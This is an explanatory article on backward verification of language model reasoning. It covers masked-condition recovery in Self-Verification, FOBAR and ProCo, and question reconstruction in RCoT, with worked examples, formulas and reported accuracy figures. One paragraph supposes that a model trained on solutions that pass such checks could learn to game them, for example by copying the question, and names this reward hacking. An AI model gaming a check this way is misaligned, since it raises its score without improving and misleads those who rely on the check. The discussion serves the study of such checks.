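# Backward Verification of Language Model Reasoning by Reconstructing the Question

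## What does it mean to check an answer backward?

Backward verification tests the answers of language models, which are programs that write text by predicting one word after another. The tester assumes an answer is true, works back from it to something in the question, and looks for a mismatch with what the question says. Language models often make plausible mistakes in problems with several steps. Working backward is an alternative to the obvious ways of catching these mistakes, which are solving the problem again and looking up the right answer.

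*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a sum. Emma has two apples, Jack has three, and a pupil has to work out how many they have together. The pupil adds two and three and writes five. To check, the pupil covers up Jack's number and works out how many apples he has if the two children have five together and Emma has two. Five minus two is three, which matches the original problem. If the pupil had written six, the same subtraction would have given Jack four apples, which contradicts the problem, so there would have to be a mistake somewhere.

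Under the *National curriculum in England*, Year 2 pupils, aged six or seven, should learn to use the link between addition and subtraction both to check calculations and to find missing numbers. The two skills are nearly the same, since checking a sum by subtraction means solving a missing-number problem whose answer the pupil already has. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, applied this kind of check to language models and called it "backward verification".

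### Basic terms

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. In the apple example, it might be "Emma has 2 apples, Jack has 3 apples, 2 + 3 = 5, so the answer is 5." In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write such text by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text a model receives as input. Eight examples were enough for most of their arithmetic tests. The technique has since become standard, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

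Chains of thought easily go wrong, because each step builds on the ones before. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which Google's LaMDA model had reached a wrong answer. They judged 46% almost correct, with only a minor fault such as a miscalculation or one missing step. The rest had larger errors of understanding or coherence.

A candidate answer is a model's answer that someone wants to test. In the apple problem, the model might give the correct answer, five, or a wrong one, such as six, and either would be a candidate. A model can give several different candidates for the same question because it picks its words partly at random.

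Self-consistency, also called majority voting, uses that randomness. The model writes many chains of thought for the same question, and the method returns the most common final answer. If 31 of 40 chains end in 5 apples, six end in 6 and three end in 1, the method returns 5. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and tested it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

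A vote fails when most of the chains share a mistake. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that in about 60% of the questions self-consistency got wrong, at least one chain had reached the right answer. A better way of choosing among the answers could get some of these questions right.

In forward self-verification, a model checks its own answer by working from question to answer, whether it rereads its work, criticises it or solves the problem again. For the apples, the model might add two and three again, or read its chain of thought line by line. Developers can train this skill directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes rewarding a model for correctly judging its own solutions, separately from the reward for solving problems.

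A backward check is any test that assumes the candidate answer and tries to recover something in the question. The pupil who covered up Jack's three apples was making one. Models that reason at length switch between forward and backward checks without being told to. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which sorts the checking steps in models' reasoning by whether they repair an error, lists both the forward "Let me recompute" and the backward "Plugging it back in, it works" as typical phrases.

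Checking an answer is different from checking the reasoning behind it. Polya asks about them separately in *How to Solve It*, a classic guide to mathematical problem-solving: "Can you check the result? Can you check the argument?" Among 50 correct answers from LaMDA, Wei and colleagues found two that the model had reached by coincidence, through faulty steps. A backward check that starts from the final number alone could correctly accept both answers, but it would not detect the faulty reasoning.

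### The three steps

In every backward check, the checker hides or discards part or all of the question, infers it from the candidate answer, and compares the result with the original. In the apple example, the pupil hides the three, infers it from the five and the two, and compares the result with the original three. The checker often hides a single condition, which is a fact given in the question, such as a number, a name or a date.

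A checker needs only the original question to mark "Jack has three apples" as right or wrong, whereas it would need an answer key to mark "five apples." Jiang and colleagues point out that when the hidden item is a number, the comparison only requires matching two strings of characters, which a few lines of ordinary code can do.

The method also doesn't need a trained verifier, a separate model that has learned to score answers. Weng and colleagues objected that training a verifier requires an extra model and a lot of human labelling, and that its scores are hard to interpret. A failed backward check at least shows a specific mismatch, such as four apples where there should have been three.

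A backward check matters most when nobody has the answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) started with tens of thousands of questions in mathematics, science and coding, and discarded their solutions. A model wrote its own solutions, filtered them and trained on those that passed. The first filter is a backward check called "cycle consistency", in which the model infers the question from the answer and compares it with the original.

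Comparing the recovered value with the original may take no extra work, but recovering it takes a language model, which can make mistakes at this step too. A false rejection is a right answer that fails the check, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer that passes. Weng and colleagues give a problem that can easily lead to false rejections. Dana worked nine hours on Friday, ten on Saturday and three on Sunday, at $13 an hour; how much did she earn over the weekend? The right answer, $169, doesn't depend on Friday's hours, so a model that has to recover the nine can only guess, and a wrong guess would count against a correct answer.

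### Three forms of the check

The pupil's check is an example of the simplest form, recovering a masked condition. The checker creates a reversed problem by blanking out one condition of the original question and stating the candidate answer as known. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Of 40 chains of thought, 24 gave 23 and 16 gave the right answer, 21, so a majority vote would have chosen wrongly. They then hid the 69 and had the model work out the total from each candidate. All ten attempts starting from 21 gave 69, while all ten starting from 23 gave 75, so the backward check correctly selected 21.

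In question reconstruction, the checker withholds the whole question, and the model writes it out again from the answer or solution alone. The model usually needs the full solution, because nobody could work out the question about Emma, Jack and their apples from "five" alone. If a chain of thought had mistakenly given Jack four apples, the rebuilt question would also give him four, and comparing it with the original would reveal the mistake. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, use reconstruction to look for conditions that a solution overlooked or made up, and for questions that it misread. The comparison is harder with this method, because two questions can be worded differently and still mean the same thing. Xue and colleagues have a language model make the comparison in several stages, and Jiang and colleagues object that such a complicated procedure may itself introduce errors.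 A reverse score measures the match, either as the similarity between the rebuilt question and the original or as the probability that a model gives to the original question when shown the response.

Backward chaining comes from automated logical reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence. It starts with the conclusion to be proved, finds premises that would establish it, and repeats this for each premise until it reaches known facts. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, contrast it with forward chaining, which starts from the facts and draws new conclusions until it reaches the one to be proved. One of their sample rules is that rough, cold people are blue. To prove that Eric is blue, backward chaining looks among the given facts for the premises that Eric is rough and that Eric is cold.

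"Backward reasoning" and "backward chaining" are worth distinguishing, although Jiang and colleagues treat them as synonyms. Recovering a masked condition means assuming the answer is true and working out what follows from it, while backward chaining means starting with the conclusion as a goal and looking for what would be enough to support it. The three steps therefore fit chaining more loosely. They are to set the facts aside, work out which ones the conclusion needs, and compare those with the facts in the question. This procedure also suits logic better than arithmetic, because countless pairs of numbers add up to five, so "five apples" does not identify a particular pair, whereas a written list of rules limits what could lead to "Eric is blue".

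### Two senses of "backward verification"

Some papers use "backward verification" for any pass-or-fail judgement on a finished answer. *Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026) defines it as a procedure that takes a problem and a candidate answer and returns PASS or FAIL. The procedure doesn't hide any part of the problem for the model to recover. In the apple example, the model would receive the whole problem and the answer five, and it could reach its verdict by adding two and three. By the definitions above, that would be forward self-verification.

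The confusion began with Weng and colleagues, who used "backward verification" for two different tests. For arithmetic, they masked conditions and had the model recover them. For general questions, they listed all the conditions together with the answer and asked the model whether it was correct, true or false. *DV-VLN* (2026) still pairs the two kinds of test in a system for navigation tasks, where a software agent follows written instructions. The system scores each possible move with two "backward checks". One is a true-or-false judgement on the move, and the other hides a key item in the instructions and counts how often the model can restore it.

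Plain substitution lies between the two senses. The model puts the answer back into the problem with every condition still visible. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, use "backward verification" to mean checking an answer against the equations, ranges and other constraints of the original problem. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, call a similar check "reverse reasoning". In their example, a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the model has to find the price of the ball. They give the model an arbitrary answer, $1, to test before it starts solving. If the ball costs $1, the bat costs $2 and the total is $3, not $1.10.

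Substitution can expose a wrong answer. The tempting answer to the puzzle, ten cents, fails because it makes the total $1.20. For the apples, though, substitution with nothing hidden just repeats the addition. A model that can see the number it is supposed to reach may also adjust its reasoning to get there. Hiding the number removes or at least reduces that risk.

From here on, "backward check" means only a test that requires recovering something in the question. Results that rest on a bare verdict or on open substitution are labeled as such, because a finding about one kind of test may not hold for another.

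### What the evidence has to settle

Zou and colleagues think backward and forward checking miss different errors. Starting from the answer avoids a long and possibly faulty derivation, but it cannot show that the answer is complete. If a problem asks for every number whose square is nine, the answer "three" passes by substitution even though minus three is missing. Forward checking can catch this omission, but it may miss a constraint somewhere in a long solution.

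Checking backward helps less if the model repeats its mistake in both directions, as it may. Suppose the question had asked how many more apples Jack has than Emma, and the model misread it as asking for the total, answering five instead of one. The backward check hides Jack's three apples and gives the model the five. If the model reads the question correctly this time, it will calculate that Jack has seven apples, and the mismatch will reveal the error. If it misreads the question again, it will subtract Emma's two apples from five and get three, so the wrong answer will pass the check. Experiments are needed to show how often that happens. Chen and colleagues describe the gains of backward checks over methods such as self-consistency as moderate, which suggests considerable overlap between the mistakes made in the two directions.

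The other question is whether the check can be gamed. A pupil checking a sum has no reason to fool the check, but training can reward a model for doing so. A method like Lee and Liang's keeps the solutions that pass and adjusts the model to produce more like them, so whatever helps a solution pass will tend to become more common, even if it doesn't make the solution right. For instance, a solution that began by copying out the question would be very easy to turn back into that question, however bad the reasoning that followed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in training or selection without getting better at what the score was meant to measure.

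## How is an answer tested by hiding a condition and recovering it?

A pupil who hides the number of Jack's apples tests one answer once. A language model may give several different answers to the same question, and it can make mistakes when recovering the hidden number as well as when solving the problem. A method therefore has to specify which numbers to hide, how many times to repeat the recovery, and what to do when the recovered number is wrong. Self-Verification (2022), FOBAR (2023) and ProCo (2024) do this in different ways, all with ordinary prompts and no extra training.

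### Counting successful recoveries

Self-Verification, the method of Weng and colleagues, begins by collecting candidates, for which the model answers the question five times.

The model then combines the question with each candidate answer to form a statement. In one example, the question is how many more apples Jackie has than Adam, and the candidates are 18 and 2. For 18, the statement is "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam." This statement is added to the original problem's conditions as if it were another given fact.

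A few lines of pattern-matching code then mask the numbers in the original conditions, replacing one at a time with "X", so a question with three numbers yields three reversed problems for each candidate answer. Take a problem about Shawn, who has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. If the candidate answer is nine, one reversed problem states that Shawn has X toys, got two from each parent and now has nine, and then asks for X. The model writes a chain of thought for this as it would for any other problem, and finds that X + 4 = 9, so X = 5. The prompt contains several solved examples of this kind for the model to imitate.

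Ordinary code compares the recovered value with the hidden one. One attempt per hidden number would leave many candidates tied, so the model makes ten attempts at each reversed problem. A candidate's score is the number of attempts that recover the hidden number, and the method chooses the candidate with the highest score. In the example about Jackie, the hidden number was 10. The model recovered it once when it assumed the answer was 18 and four times when it assumed the answer was 2, so the method chose 2.

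For a question with R numbers and P attempts at each, the score of a candidate a is

score(a) = Σₚ Σᵣ match(xₚᵣ, fᵣ)

Here fᵣ is the r-th number in the question, xₚᵣ is the value the model recovers for it on attempt p while assuming a, and match is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. The maximum score is P × R, but a right answer can score much lower. In the problem about Dana's weekend pay, which contains four numbers, the right answer scored 19 out of 40, and the irrelevant Friday hours added nothing to the score.

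For questions with no number to hide, Weng and colleagues use their true-or-false test, which is not a backward check in the strict sense. The score counts the favourable verdicts:

score(a) = Σₚ true(vₚ)

where vₚ is the p-th verdict, and true is 1 for "True" and 0 for "False". The paper prints the two formulas with their labels swapped, so the double sum over masked numbers appears as the score for true-or-false verdicts. The explanation around the formulas has them the right way round.

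Masking and the true-or-false test can disagree about the same answer. In one problem, Tim is making four gallons of lemonade for a party, each with one cup of lemon juice, and a cup takes six lemons. He is also making a fifth gallon, twice as tart, for a friend. He needs 24 lemons for the party and 12 for the friend, 36 in all. In a true-or-false run that Weng and colleagues reproduce, the model doubled the 24 lemons for the party instead of the six for a single gallon, got 48, and rejected the correct answer. When the one cup of juice was masked, the model wrote an equation that amounts to 24X + 12X = 36 and recovered X = 1. Weng and colleagues suspect that a model makes less use of the proposed answer when it has no definite number to find. Though it is a single example, the true-or-false run fits that explanation, since the model solved the problem forward again and turned to the 36 only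 at the end.

### Combining forward and backward votes

Rewriting the question as a statement can introduce errors. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a class of 50 students, of whom ten like baking, five like basketball, and the rest like either video games or music. Twice as many like music as like basketball, so ten like music and 25 like video games. A model rewriting this question with the answer 25 wrote that twice as many students like video games as like basketball. That contradicts the 25, and since the statement no longer gives the number who like music, nobody could use it to recover the 50.

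Their method, FOBAR (from "forward and backward reasoning"), skips the rewriting. Code replaces one number with x, leaves the rest of the question unchanged, and adds a fixed template. The template gives the candidate as the answer to the question above and ends with "what is the value of unknown variable x?" The method repeats this for every number, as in Self-Verification.

FOBAR also scores the candidates differently. Self-Verification can use forward votes to pick two finalists, but after that only the backward score counts. FOBAR keeps the forward votes as evidence to the end. The forward share of a candidate a is the same fraction that self-consistency uses:

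F(a) = (forward chains that end in a) ÷ (all forward chains)

For the backward share, let Z(a) be the number of backward chains, over all the masked numbers, that recover the hidden number while assuming a. With n different candidates,

B(a) = (Z(a) + ε) ÷ (sum of Z over all candidates + n × ε)

The smoothing constant ε, set to 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero when no chain recovers the hidden condition. Every candidate then has the same backward share, 1/n, so the forward votes alone determine the answer.

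A weighted geometric mean combines the two shares:

score(a) = F(a)^α × B(a)^(1−α)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the method is a majority vote, and at 0 only the backward check counts. Jiang and colleagues set α to 0.5 because they wanted the winner to have some support in both directions. The score is then the square root of F(a) × B(a), so a candidate with almost no support in one direction scores near zero, however well it does in the other.

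The formula can be applied to the puzzle about three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69, for which most forward chains gave 23 instead of 21. Because 69 is the only number written in digits in the question, there is one reversed problem for each candidate answer, and the model attempts it ten times.

| | Candidate 21 | Candidate 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward votes | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Forward share F | 0.4 | 0.6 |
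| Successful recoveries Z | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Backward share B | almost 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Score, √(F × B) | about 0.63 | about 0.0000245 |

The backward check overturns the majority vote, and 21 wins. If the scores were scaled to add up to 1, 21 would get more than 99.99%. That number reflects how unanimous the ten attempts were, not the chance that 21 is right. Jiang and colleagues also show a less lopsided outcome for the same question, where backward shares of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to scaled scores of 0.62 for 21 and 0.38 for 23.

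With two candidates and equal weights, a candidate wins if its forward and backward shares add up to more than 1. The two forward shares sum to 1, and so do the two backward shares, so F × B is greater than (1 − F) × (1 − B) exactly when F + B is greater than 1. In the less lopsided case, 21 wins because 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. To overturn a 60% majority, the minority answer needs more than 60% of the successful recoveries. A plain average of the two shares would pick the same winner whenever there are only two candidates, which helps explain why Jiang and colleagues found the plain average and the geometric mean about equally accurate.

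The forward votes can also correct the backward check. One problem asks how much money Joan found if she had 15 dimes in her jacket and four in her shorts. The expected answer is 1.9 dollars, but some chains ended in 190. The backward check scored 190 slightly higher, at 0.57 to 0.43, probably because 190 is the same sum in cents and leads back to the right number of dimes just as well. But 1.9 received 0.7 of the forward votes and 190 only 0.3. FOBAR chose 1.9 because its two shares add up to 1.13, compared with 0.87 for 190.

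If a task has no useful numbers, Jiang and colleagues hide an informative word and have the model choose it from a set of options. For example, one task is to join the last letters of "Whitney", "Erika", "Tj" and "Benito", which gives "yajo". The backward question replaces "Erika" with a blank, states the candidate answer, and offers two options: "Erika" and "Dqhjz", a decoy made by moving each letter of "Erika" back one place in the alphabet. If the candidate's second letter is "a", it matches "Erika", which ends in "a". With two options, a random guess is right half the time, so each recovery is weaker evidence than the recovery of a hidden number.

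### Accepting or rejecting one answer

Self-Verification and FOBAR choose among answers that the model has already given. ProCo, short for "progressive correction", tests one answer at a time and has the model look for another if the test fails. Wu, Zeng and colleagues developed ProCo in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024). It builds on Progressive Rectification Prompting, a method for arithmetic word problems that Wu, Jiang and Shen introduced in *Get an A in Math* (2023).

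The model first writes a single answer. ProCo then hides one condition, ideally one that matters to the solution. For arithmetic problems, a small language model called SimCSE turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. ProCo finds the sentence whose vector is closest in direction to the final question's and hides the number in that sentence, choosing at random if there are several. For other questions, the main model lists the names or concepts and picks the most relevant one to hide.

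The reversed problem is worded much like FOBAR's. It consists of the masked question, a sentence supposing that the candidate is the answer, and a request for the value of X. The model solves it once. If the hidden condition is a number, the candidate passes only if the model recovers that number.

Names and concepts need a looser test, because several of them may fit the blank. Wu and colleagues use the question of who wrote *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*, to which the right answer is B. Traven. Asked to fill in the masked title given that answer, the model named *The Death Ship*, another of his novels. An exact comparison would have rejected the correct answer. ProCo instead asks the model whether *The Death Ship* could also fill the blank if the original title does. The model judged that it could, because the same author wrote both books, so ProCo accepted B. Traven.

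This test is less secure than matching two numbers, both because it relies on a model's judgement and because its literal wording can let a wrong answer pass. Suppose the candidate had been Jack London and the model had recovered *The Call of the Wild*. Taken literally, the proposition assumes that *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre* is a correct title for a book by London, which is the point in doubt. On that assumption, X could also be *The Call of the Wild*, and the wrong author would pass. The test works only if the model goes beyond the literal wording and checks whether the two books actually have the same author.

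When a candidate answer fails, ProCo adds it to a list of suspect answers and asks the model the original question again, with a note that the answer is probably not on the list. ProCo then checks the new answer the same way, with the same condition hidden.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a puzzle about ages. Jean is two years older than Mark. Two years ago, Mark was five years older than half of Jan's age, and Jan is now 30. How old is Jean? Two years ago Jan was 28, so Mark was 14 + 5 = 19. He is now 21, and Jean is 23. The model first answered 19. ProCo replaced the five in the question with X, and the model worked back from 19 to get X = 2. This didn't match the original five, so the answer failed. After being told that the answer was probably not 19, the model answered 23. It recovered the five from that answer, and ProCo accepted it.

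In that first recovery, the model mistakenly used 15, half of Jan's present age, instead of 14. The correct value of X for an answer of 19 is 1. The mistake did no harm, because neither 1 nor the model's value of 2 equals the original value, five. A similar mistake while checking the right answer would have caused a false rejection.

The loop stops when an answer passes the check. It also stops if the model gives the same answer twice in a row, and ProCo then returns that answer even though it failed the check. This rule can keep a correct answer that the check wrongly rejected, but it can just as easily keep a wrong answer that the model repeats. Otherwise, the loop ends after three rounds, and ProCo returns the latest answer without testing it.

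### How much to hide, and what to do with the result

When a method hides only one condition, the result of the check depends on which condition it hides. Weng and colleagues rejected random selection for this reason, and in most of their experiments masking several numbers worked better than masking one. Progressive Rectification Prompting chooses the number at random. Its prompt allows the model to reply "Unknown" if the hidden number is irrelevant to the calculation, but the method still accepts an answer only if the recovered value equals the hidden number.

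ProCo's search for a key condition lowers the risk of hiding an irrelevant number but doesn't remove it. In the problem about Dana, one sentence gives her hours for Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and another gives her hourly pay. If the search selects the sentence about her hours, ProCo picks one of the three numbers at random and has a one-in-three chance of hiding the nine hours for Friday, which are irrelevant. If every number were masked in turn, the Friday hours would add little or nothing to any candidate's count, and the ranking would depend on the other three numbers.

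The choice between rewriting and a template is easier. A rewritten problem reads more naturally, as an ordinary story with one number missing, while a template keeps the original question and adds its supposed answer. But the template needs no extra call to the model and cannot change the meaning of the problem, as the rewriting did with the class of 50. ProCo uses a template too.

Ranking candidates fails in different ways from accepting or rejecting them one by one. A ranking always produces a winner, so if all the forward chains agree on a wrong answer, that answer wins whatever the backward chains recover. FOBAR's backward share is also relative, so a candidate with two successful recoveries out of 24 gets nearly the whole share if its only rival has none. ProCo can reject a lone answer and get the model to produce a new one, but it bases each verdict on a single recovery, so one error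 can make it reject a right answer. Self-Verification and FOBAR can tolerate some errors because they count many attempts.

A check may fail because the check itself is faulty. ProCo has no separate way to handle this, but BiVerify, a more recent system by Zou and colleagues, does. After a failure, it can either revise the answer or keep the answer and revise the checking procedure. Its backward step is open substitution, with algebra and constraint-solving software for the exact calculations. It accepts an answer only if it passes both the backward step and a forward check of the reasoning. Whenever it changes the answer, it discards the earlier verdicts and tests the new answer in both directions.

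### Counting the samples

Repeated recoveries take a lot of computation. FOBAR multiplies the number of different candidates by the number of masked numbers and the attempts at each reversed problem. Jiang and colleagues used eight attempts in their main experiments, so a question with two candidates and three numbers takes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 backward chains. They also sampled 40 forward chains with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and ten each with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The total for this question is therefore 88 chains with text-davinci-003 and 58 with either of the other two models.

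| Method | Forward chains | Backward chains | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | 5 | 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 | 2 to rewrite the candidates |
| FOBAR | 10 or 40 | 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 | none |
| ProCo, if it rejects one answer and accepts the next | 2 | 2 | 4 short ones to extract the answers |

Questions in GSM8K contain 3.8 numbers on average, so FOBAR would need about 61 backward chains to check two candidate answers, and about 30 more for each further candidate. It therefore needs the most chains when the model gives many different answers, which is likely on hard questions. When Weng and colleagues combined their method with self-consistency, they limited this growth by checking only the two most common answers.

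There is limited room to cut the number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that four or fewer per reversed problem were clearly too few, although the benefit of adding more soon levelled off. With two attempts, Weng and colleagues still saw some improvement over a single chain of thought, but they recommended about ten. A safer way to reduce computation is to skip the backward step when every forward chain gives the same answer, since there is then only one candidate to rank.

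ProCo needs at most seven full chains for an arithmetic question, one for the first answer and two for each of three rounds, which consist of a recovery and a new answer. It often needs fewer because it stops as soon as an answer passes. In a test on WebQ, a set of short factual questions, Wu and colleagues allowed up to five rounds, and ProCo used an average of 1,368 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 15 seconds per question. A form of forward self-verification, in which the model criticised and revised its answer in every round, used 3,446 tokens and 34 seconds. ProCo's rounds have to run one after another, but all 48 of FOBAR's backward chains can run at the same time.

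## How is the whole question rebuilt from an answer?

Comparing the rebuilt question with the original is the hard part of question reconstruction, since the two can look alike and still differ in one important detail. RCoT ("Reversing Chain-of-Thought") compares them piece by piece and gives the model feedback on its specific errors. Other methods reduce the comparison to a single score, which takes less computation but gives the model less information about its errors.

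### Comparing two questions condition by condition

Xue and colleagues follow one problem through the RCoT procedure. Lana has 72 nickels, and the question is how many stacks of eight she can make. ChatGPT's solution used five nickels per stack, divided 72 by five and rounded down to 14.

RCoT gives the model this solution without the question and prompts it to write a problem that could have led to the solution. In the rebuilt problem, Lana wants to stack her 72 nickels in piles of five.

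The model then breaks each version into a list of conditions. The original list has 72 nickels and stacks of eight, and the rebuilt list has 72 nickels and piles of five. The prompt includes an instruction to leave out conditions irrelevant to the calculation. This should keep facts such as Dana's Friday hours from causing false rejections, if the model recognises them as irrelevant.

Next, the model takes each condition in turn and judges whether it follows from the other list. If an original condition doesn't follow from the rebuilt list, the solution left it out or changed it. If a rebuilt condition doesn't follow from the original list, the solution added it. Lana's problem fails both checks, because the eight is missing from the rebuilt list and the five is new. With m original conditions and n rebuilt ones, this step takes m + n judgements. The paper gives the number as m × n, but its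 prompt has the model compare each condition with the whole opposite list.

Some errors show up only when the original and rebuilt questions are compared in one direction. In another problem, Mary has two plants on each of 40 window ledges, receives 18 more, and gives away one from each ledge. ChatGPT forgot the 18 new plants and answered 40 instead of 58. Every number in the rebuilt question was correct, so only looking for each original condition in it could reveal that the 18 plants were missing.

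A separate check compares what the original and rebuilt questions ask for. In one example, a mailman has to deliver four pieces of junk mail to each house in 81 blocks of 12 houses, and the question is how many pieces go to each block. The right answer is 48, but ChatGPT multiplied all three numbers and answered 3,888. The rebuilt question had the same conditions as the original but asked for the total number of pieces instead of the number per block.

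RCoT turns any differences into feedback. The feedback states that the answer is wrong, lists the overlooked and made-up conditions with the model's reasons for flagging them, and repeats the real question if the solution answered a different one. After such feedback, ChatGPT divided Lana's 72 nickels by eight and answered nine. RCoT doesn't check the revised answer. If there are no differences, RCoT keeps the original answer.

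### How much the comparison helps

Xue and colleagues tested RCoT on GSM8K and six other datasets. AQuA and Date contain multiple-choice questions, about algebra and calendar dates respectively, while AddSub, SingleEq, ASDiv and SVAMP contain mostly simpler word problems. Compared with a plain chain of thought, RCoT raised ChatGPT's accuracy on all seven datasets, with gains ranging from 1.1 points on SingleEq to 5.0 on Date. LLaMA-13B-Chat, a weaker open model, gained 0.7 to 4.7 points.

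A second attempt alone doesn't explain these gains. When the researchers simply told ChatGPT to double-check its answers, its accuracy on AQuA fell from 51.3% to 42.7%, whereas RCoT raised it to 55.5%. RCoT prompts the model to revise an answer only after finding a difference between the original and reconstructed questions, and the prompt specifies that difference.

The detailed comparison was essential. In one problem, Rebecca has 99 bananas, nine eggs and 27 marbles, and wants to split the eggs into groups of three. The rebuilt question grouped all the items. The model classified the two questions as essentially the same when it compared them in one step, but when it compared the conditions separately, it detected that the groups of three applied only to the eggs.

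| | Plain chain of thought | RCoT, one-step comparison | RCoT, detailed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| AQuA | 51.3% | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP | 76.7% | 76.1% | 79.6% |

With the one-step comparison, accuracy was lower than with plain chain of thought on all three datasets. RCoT keeps the original answer when it misses a difference, so missed differences like Rebecca's cannot explain the drop. The model must also have reported differences that didn't matter or didn't exist, and then replaced right answers with wrong ones. Removing stages made the results worse, although Jiang and colleagues had objected that RCoT's many stages could introduce errors.

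Even an accurate report of a difference may not lead to a better answer. One question describes a series of 11 books and 17 films. Someone has read 7 of the books and watched 21 of the films, and the question is how many more films they watched than books they read. The expected answer is 14. ChatGPT answered 10, on the assumption that nobody could watch 21 films out of 17, so the number had to be lowered to 17. RCoT flagged a mismatch in the number of films, but the model's new answer relied on the same assumption and was again 10. When a person explained that the size of the series was irrelevant, the model answered 14.

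Feedback written by people generally worked much better. With it, ChatGPT reached 94.6% on GSM8K, compared with 82.0% with RCoT's own feedback. Part of this advantage came from knowing which answers were wrong, because ChatGPT reached 86.3% when told only that an answer was wrong.

RCoT compares less favourably with self-consistency than with a single chain of thought. One run of RCoT uses about as many tokens as ten ordinary chains, so Xue and colleagues compared three runs of RCoT with a majority vote over 30 chains.

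| | RCoT, one run | Vote over 30 chains | RCoT, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| AQuA | 56.3% | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| AddSub | 87.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Date | 71.9% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| SingleEq | 92.4% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| ASDiv | 86.3% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| SVAMP | 79.7% | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| Average | 79.4% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Tokens per question | 1,831 | 5,615 | 5,453 |

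Voting, rather than rebuilding the question more often, may explain much of the jump on AQuA from 56.3% with one run to 72.8% with three. The paper attributes the 84.5% average to combining RCoT with self-consistency, so the three runs evidently include a vote. Voting helps a great deal on AQuA even without RCoT, since 30 ordinary chains reached 70.8%. Xue and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions make it easy to reach the right option by repeated guessing with faulty steps.

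The vote may not account for the whole jump. If each run on AQuA's five-option questions is right 56.3% of the time and the errors are spread evenly over the four wrong options, a vote over three independent runs should reach about 67%. The rest of the jump could be chance, as AQuA has only 254 test questions. Either way, the fairest estimate of what RCoT adds for the same amount of compute is the one-point difference between the averages of 84.5% and 83.5%.

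### Which mistakes a rebuilt question reveals

To see which errors RCoT could explain, Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by hand.

| Type of error | Explained | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Made up a condition | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Misread what the question asked | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Calculation, logic and other errors | 0 | 55 | 55 |
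| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

RCoT explained 26 of the 45 misreadings but none of the 55 other errors, because a solution with an arithmetic error still describes the right question.

In another of the paper's problems, a bridge can carry 5,000 pounds, and a truck and its driver together weigh 3,755 pounds. How many 15-pound boxes can the truck carry across? The bridge can hold another 1,245 pounds, which is 83 boxes. ChatGPT added a pound to each box for packaging and answered 77. A question rebuilt faithfully from that solution would contain 16-pound boxes, and comparing it with the original would show the mistake.

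Suppose the solution had instead used the right weight but worked out 1,245 ÷ 15 as 85. It would still mention a 5,000-pound limit, a 3,755-pound truck and 15-pound boxes, so the rebuilt question would match the original and the wrong answer would pass. A masked-condition check is better suited to this error, because with the bridge's limit hidden, 85 boxes lead to a total of 5,030 pounds instead of 5,000.

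The error counts also help explain why RCoT's gains are modest. ChatGPT got 21% of the GSM8K questions wrong with a plain chain of thought. If the 100 errors are typical of that dataset, RCoT could explain the mistake in about 5.5% of all questions, but its actual gain was three points. Unsuccessful revisions and false alarms probably account for much of the difference.

### Scoring the match by similarity

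An input with a fixed structure doesn't need a detailed comparison of conditions. In *Char2char Generation with Reranking for the E2E NLG Challenge*, Agarwal, Dymetman and Gaussier (2018) worked on a system that turned short lists of facts about restaurants into sentences. The system tended to leave facts out, so they trained a second model to rebuild the list from each candidate sentence. They then measured the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the rebuilt list into the original. They chose the first candidate with a distance of zero, or the forward model's top-ranked candidate if there was none.

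Agarwal and colleagues say this reranking made the sentences more complete. But the score on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with human-written reference texts, fell slightly, from 0.667 to 0.666.

Edit distance is a poor measure for ordinary questions because it counts harmless changes of wording as mismatches. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) instead compares meanings to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements made up by a language model.

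The method starts with a prompt that contains several solved examples, each a question followed by its answer. For the backward step, the method reverses the order within each pair and puts the new answer at the end, so that the natural continuation is a question. The model writes K such questions. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors as SimCSE does for ProCo, then measures how close each one is to the original:

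similarity = (1/K) × Σₖ cos(e(Q), e(Qₖ))

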